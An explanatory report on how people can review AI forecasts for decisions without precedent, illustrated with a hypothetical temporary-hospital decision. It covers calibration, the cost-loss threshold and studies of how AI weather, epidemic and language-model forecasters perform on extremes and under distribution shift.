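# Human Oversight of AI Forecasts in Decisions Without Precedent

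## What AI forecasts are and what makes a decision unprecedented

An AI forecast is a prediction about a future event or quantity that a trained model produces, with or without a stated probability. Developers supply the model with past examples, and a computer adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs closely match those examples, so nobody has to write its rules by hand. Weather services run AI forecasts every day, planners use them for electricity demand and supply chains, and newer systems use news reports to estimate the probability of a political or economic event. Human oversight means that a person checks the forecast and decides what to do with it before anyone acts on it.

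Overseeing AI forecasts is fairly easy when the same decision is made every week, because anyone can look up how the last hundred forecasts turned out. It is much harder when the decision has few or no precedents, as with a new disease or a storm stronger than any on record. In an invented example, the hospital case, a health authority has four weeks of data on a new infection and must decide whether to open a temporary hospital at a cost of 10 million. A surge of patients beyond what existing hospitals can treat would cause a loss of 60 million, which the temporary hospital would prevent entirely. The AI forecast gives a 10% chance of a surge, because one of ten comparable past outbreaks had one.

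### Three kinds of AI forecast

The oldest kind of AI forecast comes from models fitted to numerical series, which are repeated measurements of one quantity, such as daily hospital admissions. Statisticians traditionally fitted a separate model to each series. Developers now also build time-series foundation models, such as Chronos-2, TimesFM, Moirai-2.0 and Toto, which learn from thousands of series in advance, according to *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares the way these models continue a series they were not trained on, without anyone re-estimating their parameters, to the way a language model continues a prompt.

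Some of these models output a single number for each future date, while others output a probability distribution. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) describes the field as moving toward distributions. A decision-maker can't tell from a forecast of "340 admissions next Tuesday" how likely 500 would be, but can use a distribution to work out the chance that admissions exceed the number of beds.

AI weather models learn from reconstructions of past weather. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run operationally since February 2025. The developers trained it on a global record covering 1979 to 2022, then on the centre's analyses of the atmosphere from 2016 to 2022. The model takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and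 predicts temperature, wind, humidity, rain and other variables at points across the globe six hours ahead. It then uses its prediction as new input and repeats the step, so forty steps make a ten-day forecast.

A conventional weather model calculates each step from physical laws. The Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* explains that an AI model instead learns patterns in data, and the British weather service sees it as a complement to physics-based models rather than a replacement. An earlier version of AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, could forecast negative rainfall until its developers built limits into the output. AI models still depend on physics indirectly. In *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, Jacobs cites an official at NOAA, the American weather agency, who credits much of the models' skill to training data that came mainly from older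 physical models. NOAA now runs an AI model that gives one forecast, another that gives a range of outcomes, and a hybrid of AI and conventional ensembles. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system, still being tested, that forecasts directly from observations without a physics-based estimate of the current atmosphere.

Language-model forecasters, the newer kind, are systems built on a large language model that read news and data and estimate the probability of an event. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design, in which the system searches news sources and produces several forecasts of the same event. A supervising model reconciles the forecasts, and a statistical correction then adjusts for language models' known biases in stating probabilities. According to *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), these systems differ from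 older forecasters because they draw their evidence from scattered text and context rather than a well-defined historical series. They can therefore answer questions for which no such series exists, but their accuracy varies considerably from one set of questions to another.

The 10% in the hospital case could have come from a language-model forecaster that searched for earlier outbreaks or from a statistical model fitted to them, but either way it is based on ten cases.

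### Few cases, and cases from a world that has gone

Data are sparse when there are too few comparable past cases to estimate, with useful precision, the quantity that the decision depends on. The same data can therefore be plentiful for one question and sparse for another. The years 1979 to 2022 contain about 64,000 six-hour steps of weather, which is enough to learn how an ordinary front crosses the Atlantic, but only a handful of those steps belong to the most violent storms.

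Ten outbreaks are a small sample for nearly any question. If the true chance of a surge were 30%, three times the forecast, ten independent outbreaks would still produce one surge or none about 15% of the time. So one surge in ten outbreaks is consistent with a true chance well above or below 10%.

Distribution shift is a different problem, in which the world changes so that new cases no longer resemble those the model learned from. It can occur even when data are plentiful. Ten years of daily admissions for an infectious disease make more than 3,600 data points, but if a vaccine was introduced last month, nearly all of them describe the population before vaccination. Conversely, a river whose valley has not changed in a century may have only thirty years of flow records. Those records are all still good evidence, but they are too few to support a reliable estimate of the flood that comes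 once in a hundred years.

More old records would help with the river but not with the vaccinated population, where they might make forecasts worse by outweighing the few new ones. Weather modellers deliberately accept fewer years of data in exchange for more relevant ones. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) explains that the developers finish training on data from 2016 to 2022 partly to bring the model into line with the current climate, and partly because the observations from those years are better and denser.

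Shift is also harder to notice from the data than a shortage of cases. A well-made model should give a wide range when it has few cases, but after a shift it can give a narrow range in the wrong place because its training data does not record the change. A person may hear about the vaccine on the day it is approved, which gives them an advantage over a model that has not been given that fact. But their sense of how admissions normally behave also comes from before the change, and they may know that something has changed without knowing by how much.

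The hospital case probably has both problems. There are only ten outbreaks, and nobody knows yet whether this infection behaves like the ones that caused them.

### Risk, uncertainty and the reference class

The economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) gives the classic account of why the odds in some decisions can't be calculated. Knight used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as in insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where the distribution is unknown, usually because the situation is so unusual that there are no similar cases to group it with. A fire insurer deals with risk, while a health authority facing a new infection is much closer to uncertainty.

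Knight also thought, though people who cite his distinction tend to leave this out, that when only a single decision is at issue, it makes no difference to conduct whether a person faces risk or uncertainty. The person turns an opinion into something like "so many successes in so many trials" and acts on it as on any other probability. This is right for an authority that must act today, since a 10% from a thin record and a 10% from a fair ten-sided die justify the same action. If the authority can wait, the difference matters, because further information is worth more when the probability is shaky. Another week of data on a new infection could easily move 10% to 5% or to 30%, whereas another week of watching a die would not change its odds.

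Most forecasts of unprecedented events try to turn uncertainty back into risk by finding a reference class, the set of past cases judged similar enough to the present one to learn from. But any case belongs to many reference classes. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) retell a puzzle about the chance that Alfred, who attended a rodeo, got in without paying. Of everyone who attended, 99% did not pay. Alfred is a former Boy Scout and a Canadian. Only 10% of the former Scouts there did not pay, and about a third of the Canadians did not. Nobody else there was both, so the most specific class has no data beyond Alfred himself.

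Machine learning has the same problem because, as Roth and Tolbert point out, training a model amounts to finding such groupings automatically. They argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes many predictions. If two models disagree about thousands of patients, those patients form a group, and their outcomes will show that at least one of the models is wrong. This test is not possible with a single outbreak. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that treating probability as a personal degree of belief does not avoid the problem, since subjective and other accounts of probability run into their own versions of it.

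A person or an algorithm chose the ten outbreaks, and that choice affects the forecast the authority receives. If a reviewer judged that only five of them resembled the present infection, including the one with the surge, the forecast would double from 10% to 20%, even though the data were the same.

### Base rate, calibration and the Brier score

The reviewer will need three measures that forecasters use, which can be illustrated with weather forecasts. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) scored ten forecasts of rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the base rate, meaning how often the event happened in the reference class, was 30%. In the hospital case, the base rate is 10%, and the AI forecast is simply that base rate.

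Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gave a 20% chance of rain on 50 days and it rained on 10 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If it rained on 20, the observed frequency was 40%, twice the stated probability.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still not be much use. Somebody who gave 30% on each of Brier's ten occasions would have matched the frequency exactly without distinguishing a wet day from a dry one. The Brier score catches this. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. The constant 30% earns (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on each of the three wet occasions and 0.3² = 0.09 on each of the seven dry ones, for an average of 0.21. The real forecasts scored about 0.095, less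 than half of that. (Brier's own figures are twice as large, because he added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain".)

Scoring doesn't work well on a single event. A forecast that gives a surge a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.81 if the surge comes and 0.01 if it does not. Neither score shows whether 10% was the right forecast, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, mentions the common complaint that probability forecasts are never wrong. The complaint is easy to answer for hundreds of rain forecasts, which can be checked against how often it rained, but it has some force for a new infection.

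### From a probability to a decision

Decision-makers need a rule for turning a probability into a choice about whether to act. Richardson, a forecaster at ECMWF, sets out the simplest one, the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century. Protection costs *C* whether or not the event happens. Without protection, the event causes a loss *L*. If the probability of the event is *q*, the average cost of doing nothing is *q* × *L*. Acting is therefore cheaper when *C* is less than *q* × *L*, or equivalently when *q* is above the decision threshold, *C*/*L*.

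In the hospital case, with costs in millions, the sums are these:

| | Surge | No surge | Average cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the hospital | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do not open it | 60 | 0 | 6 |

The threshold is 10/60, or 16.7%. The forecast is 10%, so by this rule the authority should not open the hospital.

The threshold depends only on the stakes, not on the model, so a reviewer may agree with the 10% and still dispute the decision. If the loss had been more than 100 million, the threshold would have fallen below 10% and the same forecast would have justified opening. The threshold is usually low when protection costs much less than the loss. Richardson collects estimates of *C*/*L* from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. People in those trades benefit from taking precautions even when a forecast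 makes the bad outcome look unlikely.

According to Richardson, the rule requires reliable probabilities, consequences that can be expressed as numbers such as money, and a user who cares only about average expense over the long run. Road gritting meets these conditions fairly well, because the gritters face the same choice on many nights each winter and the errors average out. The health authority chooses only once, some of its losses would be deaths, and the reliability of the 10% is in doubt. The rule is still the natural place to start, because it shows how much the forecast would have to change to alter the decision. Researchers also judge AI forecasts by the decisions they lead to. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) compares AI and physics-based weather models on tasks from farming, civil protection and renewable energy, and examines how far good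 calibration leads to good decisions.

Faced with the 10%, the person reviewing it can do five things:

- Accept the forecast and leave the hospital closed.
- Adjust it, which means changing the number while still using it as the starting point. Moving 10% to 14% changes nothing in practice; moving it to 20% opens the hospital.
- Override it, by replacing the forecast with a different judgement or by opening the hospital against its recommendation.
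- Ask for more information, such as a fifth week of data, and accept that the surge may arrive first.
- Choose an action that depends less on the forecast, for instance preparing the site and the staff without yet opening.

Olavson makes a good argument for putting human time into a choice like this one. His paper from Google, *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting*, separates routine forecasts, which are frequent and do little harm when wrong, from strategic ones, where a single error is expensive. His example is data-centre capacity, which the company must plan years ahead. It is one global series with a short history, so there is little past data for testing a model and there are no parallel series to show how wide the forecast range should be. He argues that human review is worthwhile there because each forecast has such large consequences.

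The official who reviews the 10% forecast also has little to go on. They have probably lived through fewer outbreaks than the ten in the model's record, have never seen this infection, and have no evidence of whether past overrides of similar forecasts helped. Statistical methods have often beaten expert judgement where data are plentiful, and a lack of data does not make the expert better. The official may, however, know a relevant fact that the model has not been given. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of a forecasting textbook, advises people to change a statistical forecast only when they have important information of this kind, and warns that forecasters otherwise tend to see patterns in noise. In the fourth week of a new outbreak, it is often hard to tell whether the official has such information or is seeing a pattern in noise.

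## Where models trained on past data fail in new conditions

The official with the 10% forecast could judge it better if they knew how similar models tend to fail. The best evidence comes from weather, where forecasters run AI and physics-based models side by side and can check both against what happened. Epidemics and house prices are harder to learn from because people react to them and to forecasts of them, but they are more like the hospital case.

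### Why errors grow outside the training range

Training rewards a model for being close on average, and rare cases barely affect an average. Suppose one temperature reading in 10,000 is extreme, and a model is off by 10 degrees on that reading and by 1 degree on every other. The extreme reading adds 10²/10,000 = 0.01 to the average squared error, and the ordinary ones add about 1. Halving the error on the extreme reading would lower the average by 0.0075, about as much as reducing the ordinary error from 1 degree to 0.996. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that tropical cyclones fill only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. The most violent cyclones fill far fewer.

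Training a model to minimise squared error also pulls its forecasts towards the average. If the same morning conditions lead to 36 degrees half the time and 44 degrees the other half, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40, a temperature that never occurs. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that models trained this way tend to smooth out sharp features such as peaks in wind speed. Newer probabilistic models avoid this smoothing because their developers train them to reproduce the whole distribution of outcomes. But these models learn from the same historical record, so Zhang and colleagues expect them to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather.

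The third reason is that models can fit the same past data and still disagree about conditions outside it. Two curves can match every past outbreak of up to 500 admissions a day almost perfectly, yet predict 600 and 2,000 admissions a day for the next one. A physics-based weather model has equations that still apply in a record storm, but a purely data-driven model has no such equations to constrain it. A person can sometimes supply a missing constraint. An epidemiologist, for instance, knows that an infection can't keep doubling once most people are immune, even if the curve keeps rising.

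### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues compared forecasts of weather that lay beyond the training data. They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, the period on which most of the AI models had trained. They counted any reading in 2018 or 2020 that went past one of these limits as a record.

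In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one in 1,100 of that year's twice-daily readings was a heat record. Not all of the heat records were extreme in absolute terms, since a mild January day can break the January record at a temperature the same place reaches every April.

The AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, plus operational versions of the first two. The physics-based model was ECMWF's high-resolution HRES. Across all the weather of 2020, every AI model beat HRES on wind speed at nearly all lead times (the time between forecast and event), and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had lower errors at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in forecasts made only a few days ahead and smaller beyond five days.

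AI forecasts were consistently too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. In forecasts made two days ahead, their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and it underestimated large heat and wind records only mildly. Zhang and colleagues compare the AI models' behaviour to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

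The AI models also predicted too few records, while HRES predicted about as many as occurred. GraphCast raised more false alarms than HRES for any given share of records caught.

A test limited to days when a record fell can favour a model that predicts extremes too often, because it excludes the model's false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on cases where both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one followed. HRES still did better, though this comparison included far fewer cases.

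The huge counts overstate the independent evidence, since one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells. The study also covers only two years and leaves out rainfall. I still give the study a good deal of weight because the same one-sided error appears in both years and across seasons and climate zones.

The AI models also tended to miss the same records, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. A reviewer who sees three of them forecast that a heatwave will not break the record therefore has weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would provide.

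### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed training data on purpose to test the effect of particular gaps, which a comparison of finished models can't show. They trained five versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model from the chip company Nvidia. They trained one on the full record and another on a record with random samples missing. For the third, they removed every sample between 1979 and 2015 that contained a tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5 anywhere in the world. The fourth version's training data lacked such storms only in the North Atlantic, and the fifth's only in the western Pacific.

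The models then forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The version trained on the full record and the version trained with random gaps both predicted that the storms would intensify. The version trained without strong cyclones failed entirely, and the success of the version with random gaps rules out a mere shortage of data as the cause. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all the forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones had the storm weakening. Lower pressure at the centre means a stronger storm, and these forecasts never went below 980 hectopascals, a Category 2 value, while the reference data showed 960.

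All five training sets included pressures that low, from winter storms in the middle latitudes. Those examples didn't help the model in the tropics because a different process had produced them. Low pressure and high wind are closely linked in the tropics, but other influences blur that relationship in the middle latitudes.

Removing strong storms in a single ocean from the training data weakened the forecasts much less. Both versions trained this way still forecast strong storms in the ocean where their training data had none, though less well than the version trained on the full record.

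Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found what looks like the same transfer in a real disaster. In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The previous maximum in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both predicted a peak above 50 mm. Fuxi got the timing right but predicted a peak below 33 mm.

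The study uses "translocation" for learning from similar events elsewhere and "extrapolation" for learning from weaker local events. During the training years, storms of the same type as Dubai's, with at least as much rain, had struck other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers found signs that the models had drawn on these storms and no evidence of extrapolation. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS without those storms would have settled the question but required too much computing, so they relied on partial retraining and on tracing which regions influenced the forecast. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm quite accurately, so the case does not show that AI models outperform physics-based ones.

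For a reviewer, then, whether something has happened locally before matters less than whether the training data include an equally severe case with the same cause from anywhere. If the new infection spreads like one that overwhelmed hospitals in another country, and that outbreak is among the ten in the training data, a model may cope with a surge larger than any the authority has seen. An expert in transmission can help judge whether the causes match, because two cases can look alike on the obvious measure but differ in important ways, as the winter storms did.

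### How AI did in real hurricane seasons

It would be easy to conclude from this that hurricane forecasters should avoid AI. The record of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) shows otherwise. The centre began using AI models in 2025, and Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compare its official forecasts with those of Google DeepMind's cyclone model. These are the average errors for the Atlantic, with track (the storm's position) in nautical miles and intensity (its maximum wind) in knots:

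| Hours ahead | Track, official | Track, DeepMind | Intensity, official | Intensity, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 20.4 | 21.9 |

DeepMind's track error was 18% lower than the official forecast's at three days. The official forecast was slightly more accurate at five days, but that comparison included only 59 forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model was clearly more accurate on track at longer range, with a five-day error of 87.3 nautical miles against 111.9 for the official forecast, but it was less accurate on intensity at every lead time.

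Three Atlantic hurricanes reached Category 5 that season, a number that only 2005 has exceeded. One of them, Melissa, struck Jamaica, and NOAA ranks DeepMind's model as the best individual model for Melissa's track.

This doesn't contradict the FourCastNet experiment, because a Category 5 hurricane is not new to DeepMind's model. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), which the model's developers wrote with NHC staff and others, the model learns from global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. For each test year, the developers retrained it on data up to the end of the previous year. The verification is good evidence that AI can forecast rare, violent storms when the training data contain many similar ones, but it provides little evidence about how well AI would forecast a storm outside that range.

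The cyclone database also addresses a flaw in global weather records, which average conditions over squares about 28 km wide and so understate the winds in the narrow ring around a hurricane's eye where they are strongest. A model that learns only from those records will forecast storms that are too weak, even if it learns perfectly. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AI model forecast storm tracks very well in 2025 but showed essentially no skill at forecasting intensity. According to Cangialosi and colleagues, ECMWF's physics-based global model also had little or no intensity skill that year, so machine learning is not the only cause.

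Chalumeau and colleagues tested whether newer probabilistic models have escaped these problems, using 178 cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 2025. DeepMind's FGN, a general weather model, forecast storm locations better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But the peak winds it forecast were still too weak at short and medium range, and its ranges of outcomes were not well calibrated. Although its developers had trained it further on sharper operational data, the strength of its storms remained closer to that in the coarser data it was first trained on. A reviewer could reasonably trust such a model's forecasts of a storm's path but doubt its forecasts of wind speed.

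Human forecasters have improved on the models most in predicting storm intensity. Rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, is among the hardest things to predict. Cangialosi and colleagues found that, for storms that rapidly intensified from 2023 to 2025, official forecasts caught more episodes than the models did and had a better balance of hits, misses and false alarms. DeepMind's model ran in only the last of those seasons, so the result mainly applies to older models. Forecasters also see the models' output before they decide, so the study compares people using models with models alone.

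The 2026 season runs until 30 November, and its figures are provisional. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) cites data from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, in which DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than any other publicly available guidance up to 6 September. In October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) reports that three days earlier the main physics-based models predicted landfall in Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's had predicted Florida from the start. The NHC's director, Michael Brennan, said the official intensity forecasts for Isaias were 20% to 40% better than DeepMind's, and that DeepMind's model had done poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific.

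The NHC blends the best AI and physics-based models. Meteorologists can't always explain why the AI models are right. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy admits that this makes forecasters uncomfortable. They can accept it partly because, unlike the health authority, they have hundreds of forecasts to check each season.

### When people change their behaviour

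People change their behaviour when they read about an epidemic or a housing boom, whereas forecasts do not affect a hurricane's course. A model fitted to people's earlier behaviour can therefore quickly become inaccurate. The best-known examples are old and involve simpler models than today's, but the problem remains.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American research teams sent weekly forecasts to a shared collection, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024), Lopez and colleagues evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams, made between August 2020 and December 2021. Over the whole period, most models beat a naive baseline that carried the latest weekly count forward unchanged, but they did worst when cases were rising or falling fast. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, ranges that should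 have contained the outcome 95% of the time contained it less than half the time.

Those were the weeks when hospitals most needed the forecasts. Some of the models were epidemiological simulations with equations for how infections spread, the kind of constraint that helps a physics-based weather model. But the equations depend on how often people meet, how many get tested and which variant is circulating, and all of these were changing. A local official might have known that schools were about to reopen, but not how many infections that would cause.

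Google Flu Trends failed in a different way, because the relationship between searches and illness changed. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate flu levels from search queries faster than doctors' reports could. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) reports that it missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. After a revision, it overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Official flu reports that were already weeks old gave a better estimate. Its designers had searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, which made it easy to pick up terms that tracked winter rather than flu. Google also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting related searches, so people made flu-related searches for reasons other than being ill.

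Zillow, an American property website, bought houses from their owners and resold them within months, relying on a model's forecast of the resale price. In November 2021 it announced that it would close its home-buying business. It had written down the value of its houses by about $304 million in a single quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The losses are often blamed on a bad algorithm, but Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices.

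The size of Zillow's loss depended on how wrong its forecasts were and on how the company used them. It bought about 9,700 houses that quarter and sold about 3,000. If a dealer's forecasts are 5% too high and it loses $10,000 on each house, it loses $10 million on 1,000 houses and $100 million on 10,000. Owners who know their own houses also tend to accept offers that are too high and refuse those that are too low, so a buyer can overpay on average even if its forecasts are right on average.

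In the hospital case, too, the error could have been in the forecast or in the decision threshold. If the true chance of a surge was 30% and the model gave 10%, the forecast was wrong. But if 10% was right and a surge would have cost 150 million rather than 60 million, the threshold should have been 6.7%, and replacing the model would not have prevented the mistake.

### Very short series and sudden breaks

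Time-series foundation models may help less with sparse data than they seem to. They have learned patterns from thousands of other series, but four weekly counts of a new infection give little indication of which patterns apply. Most of the forecast's shape has to come from the other series, and the reviewer usually doesn't know whether any of them tracked an outbreak.

A structural break, meaning a lasting change in how a series behaves, makes it hard to choose which data to use. After a new vaccine, for example, the long history is mostly out of date and the recent weeks are too few. Running the model on each takes little work, and if the two forecasts differ widely, the reviewer learns that the answer depends on how much of the past data is still relevant.

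*Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (Toner et al., 2025) tested several well-known pretrained models on demand for cloud computing. Simple linear methods consistently beat them, and some of the pretrained models suddenly produced erratic, random-looking forecasts. The paper did not test very short series or a clean structural break, and newer models have appeared since. Still, its results show that broad pretraining can fail on an unfamiliar kind of series, and that it is worth running a simple method alongside a pretrained one.

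### Failures a reviewer can recognise

A damped extreme typically appears as a forecast just short of the highest value in the training data while people on the spot describe conditions as exceptional. The reviewer can ask the developer for that highest value, which in the hospital case would be the worst admissions figure among the ten outbreaks. A forecast that fits this pattern is probably too low, though the reviewer can't tell by how much. Raising every forecast would be a mistake, because the AI weather models that Zhang and colleagues tested had only small biases across all weather. Before raising a forecast, the reviewer needs a separate reason to expect a record.

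Predicting a turning point too late can cause harm even when a model is accurate on average. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse than they did on rare tracks with a sudden turn, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Repeated revisions in the same direction can be a sign that a model is lagging behind events. If the forecast chance of a surge goes from 10% to 12%, 15% and 19% over successive weeks, the model may be following the outbreak rather than anticipating it, since a good forecast would already include any predictable rise. Large swings back and forth suggest that the model is unstable. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call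 the shots* that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that specialists use experience to decide which to believe.

An authority can have grounds to suspect that a model's intervals are too narrow after only four weeks of data. If the model's 95% ranges are sound and its weekly errors are independent, the chance that two or more of the four outcomes fall outside them is about 1.4%. The evidence is somewhat weaker in practice, because one unforeseen change can push outcomes outside the range for several weeks in a row.

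The response to a forecast can also change the data later used to judge it. If the authority publishes a warning and people stay at home, the surge may never arrive, and an accurate forecast will look like a false alarm. If it opens the temporary hospital, doctors may admit milder cases because beds are available, and a model based on admissions will show a growing outbreak. A reviewer can guard against this by recording the date of every change in warnings, testing and admission rules, and by comparing admissions with a measure that new beds affect less, such as the amount of virus in waste water.

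## Where language-model forecasters succeed and fail

Language-model forecasters can read the news, so they can use the information that a regulator approved a vaccine yesterday or that schools reopen on Monday. This should help in the conditions where older models fail. By the end of 2026, the best of these systems were roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters in public tests. But most of the test questions were more ordinary than the hospital case, and there is much less evidence about harder kinds of questions.

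### How a system reaches a probability

A typical system puts a general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a scaffold, a program that leads the model through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources.

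The health authority would also need a precise question, such as whether patients will outnumber available beds on any day in the next three months. The system would split this into smaller questions, perhaps how fast cases are doubling, what share of patients need a bed and whether the government is likely to close schools. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a system from the company Cassi AI that works this way. It generates the smaller questions and search queries, then retrieves material and filters it for relevance and recency.

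The system then looks for a base rate, here one surge in ten outbreaks, and adjusts the probability up or down for whatever is different this time. Usually several models, or several runs of one model, do this separately. Another model then reconciles their answers, as in Cassi's system, or the program takes the median. If five runs give 6%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 30%, the median is 10%. An official who sees only the 10% doesn't learn that one run was well above the 16.7% threshold for opening the hospital.

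As a last step, many developers recalibrate the answer, for instance by lowering forecasts of 90% if such events have happened only 80% of the time. According to *FutureEval*, a 2026 post by the forecasting platform Metaculus, which runs tournaments for AI systems, most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate them and keep them between a fixed minimum and maximum. Winners also used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for other bots. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model.

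Recalibration assumes that the new question is like the old ones. A correction learned from hundreds of questions about elections and company results may not suit an outbreak. A fixed minimum probability can also settle a decision by itself. If a system never goes below 5%, an orchard owner who protects the trees whenever the risk is above 3% would have to protect them every night.

Developers improve these systems by giving them snapshots of old data and scoring their forecasts of events that have since happened. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) points out that humans cannot forget an outcome to practise forecasting it again. But these backtests are misleading if information about the outcomes leaks into the old data.

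### How the best systems compare with the best people

The Forecasting Research Institute uses ForecastBench to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments. The benchmark's questions are either "dataset" questions, generated by templates from data series such as economic statistics and share prices, or "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

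In July 2026, the institute reported that it could not statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the best of them, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results do not establish that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

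The columnist Tim Harford, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* (2026), gives scores on the benchmark's accuracy index, where higher is better. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, members of the public 62.8, and language models without special tuning a little over 61. Most officials are not superforecasters, so an official who disagrees with a leading system on an everyday question should suspect their own judgement first.

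AI systems have also done well in open competition. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. The Cup is a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants but only about fifty questions, so the results depend heavily on luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares results like these to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

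Metaculus runs a stricter test in its FutureEval series. Ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question for a team of the best bots against the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
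|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave that outcome 60%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%. The summer gap is therefore tiny, but its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction.

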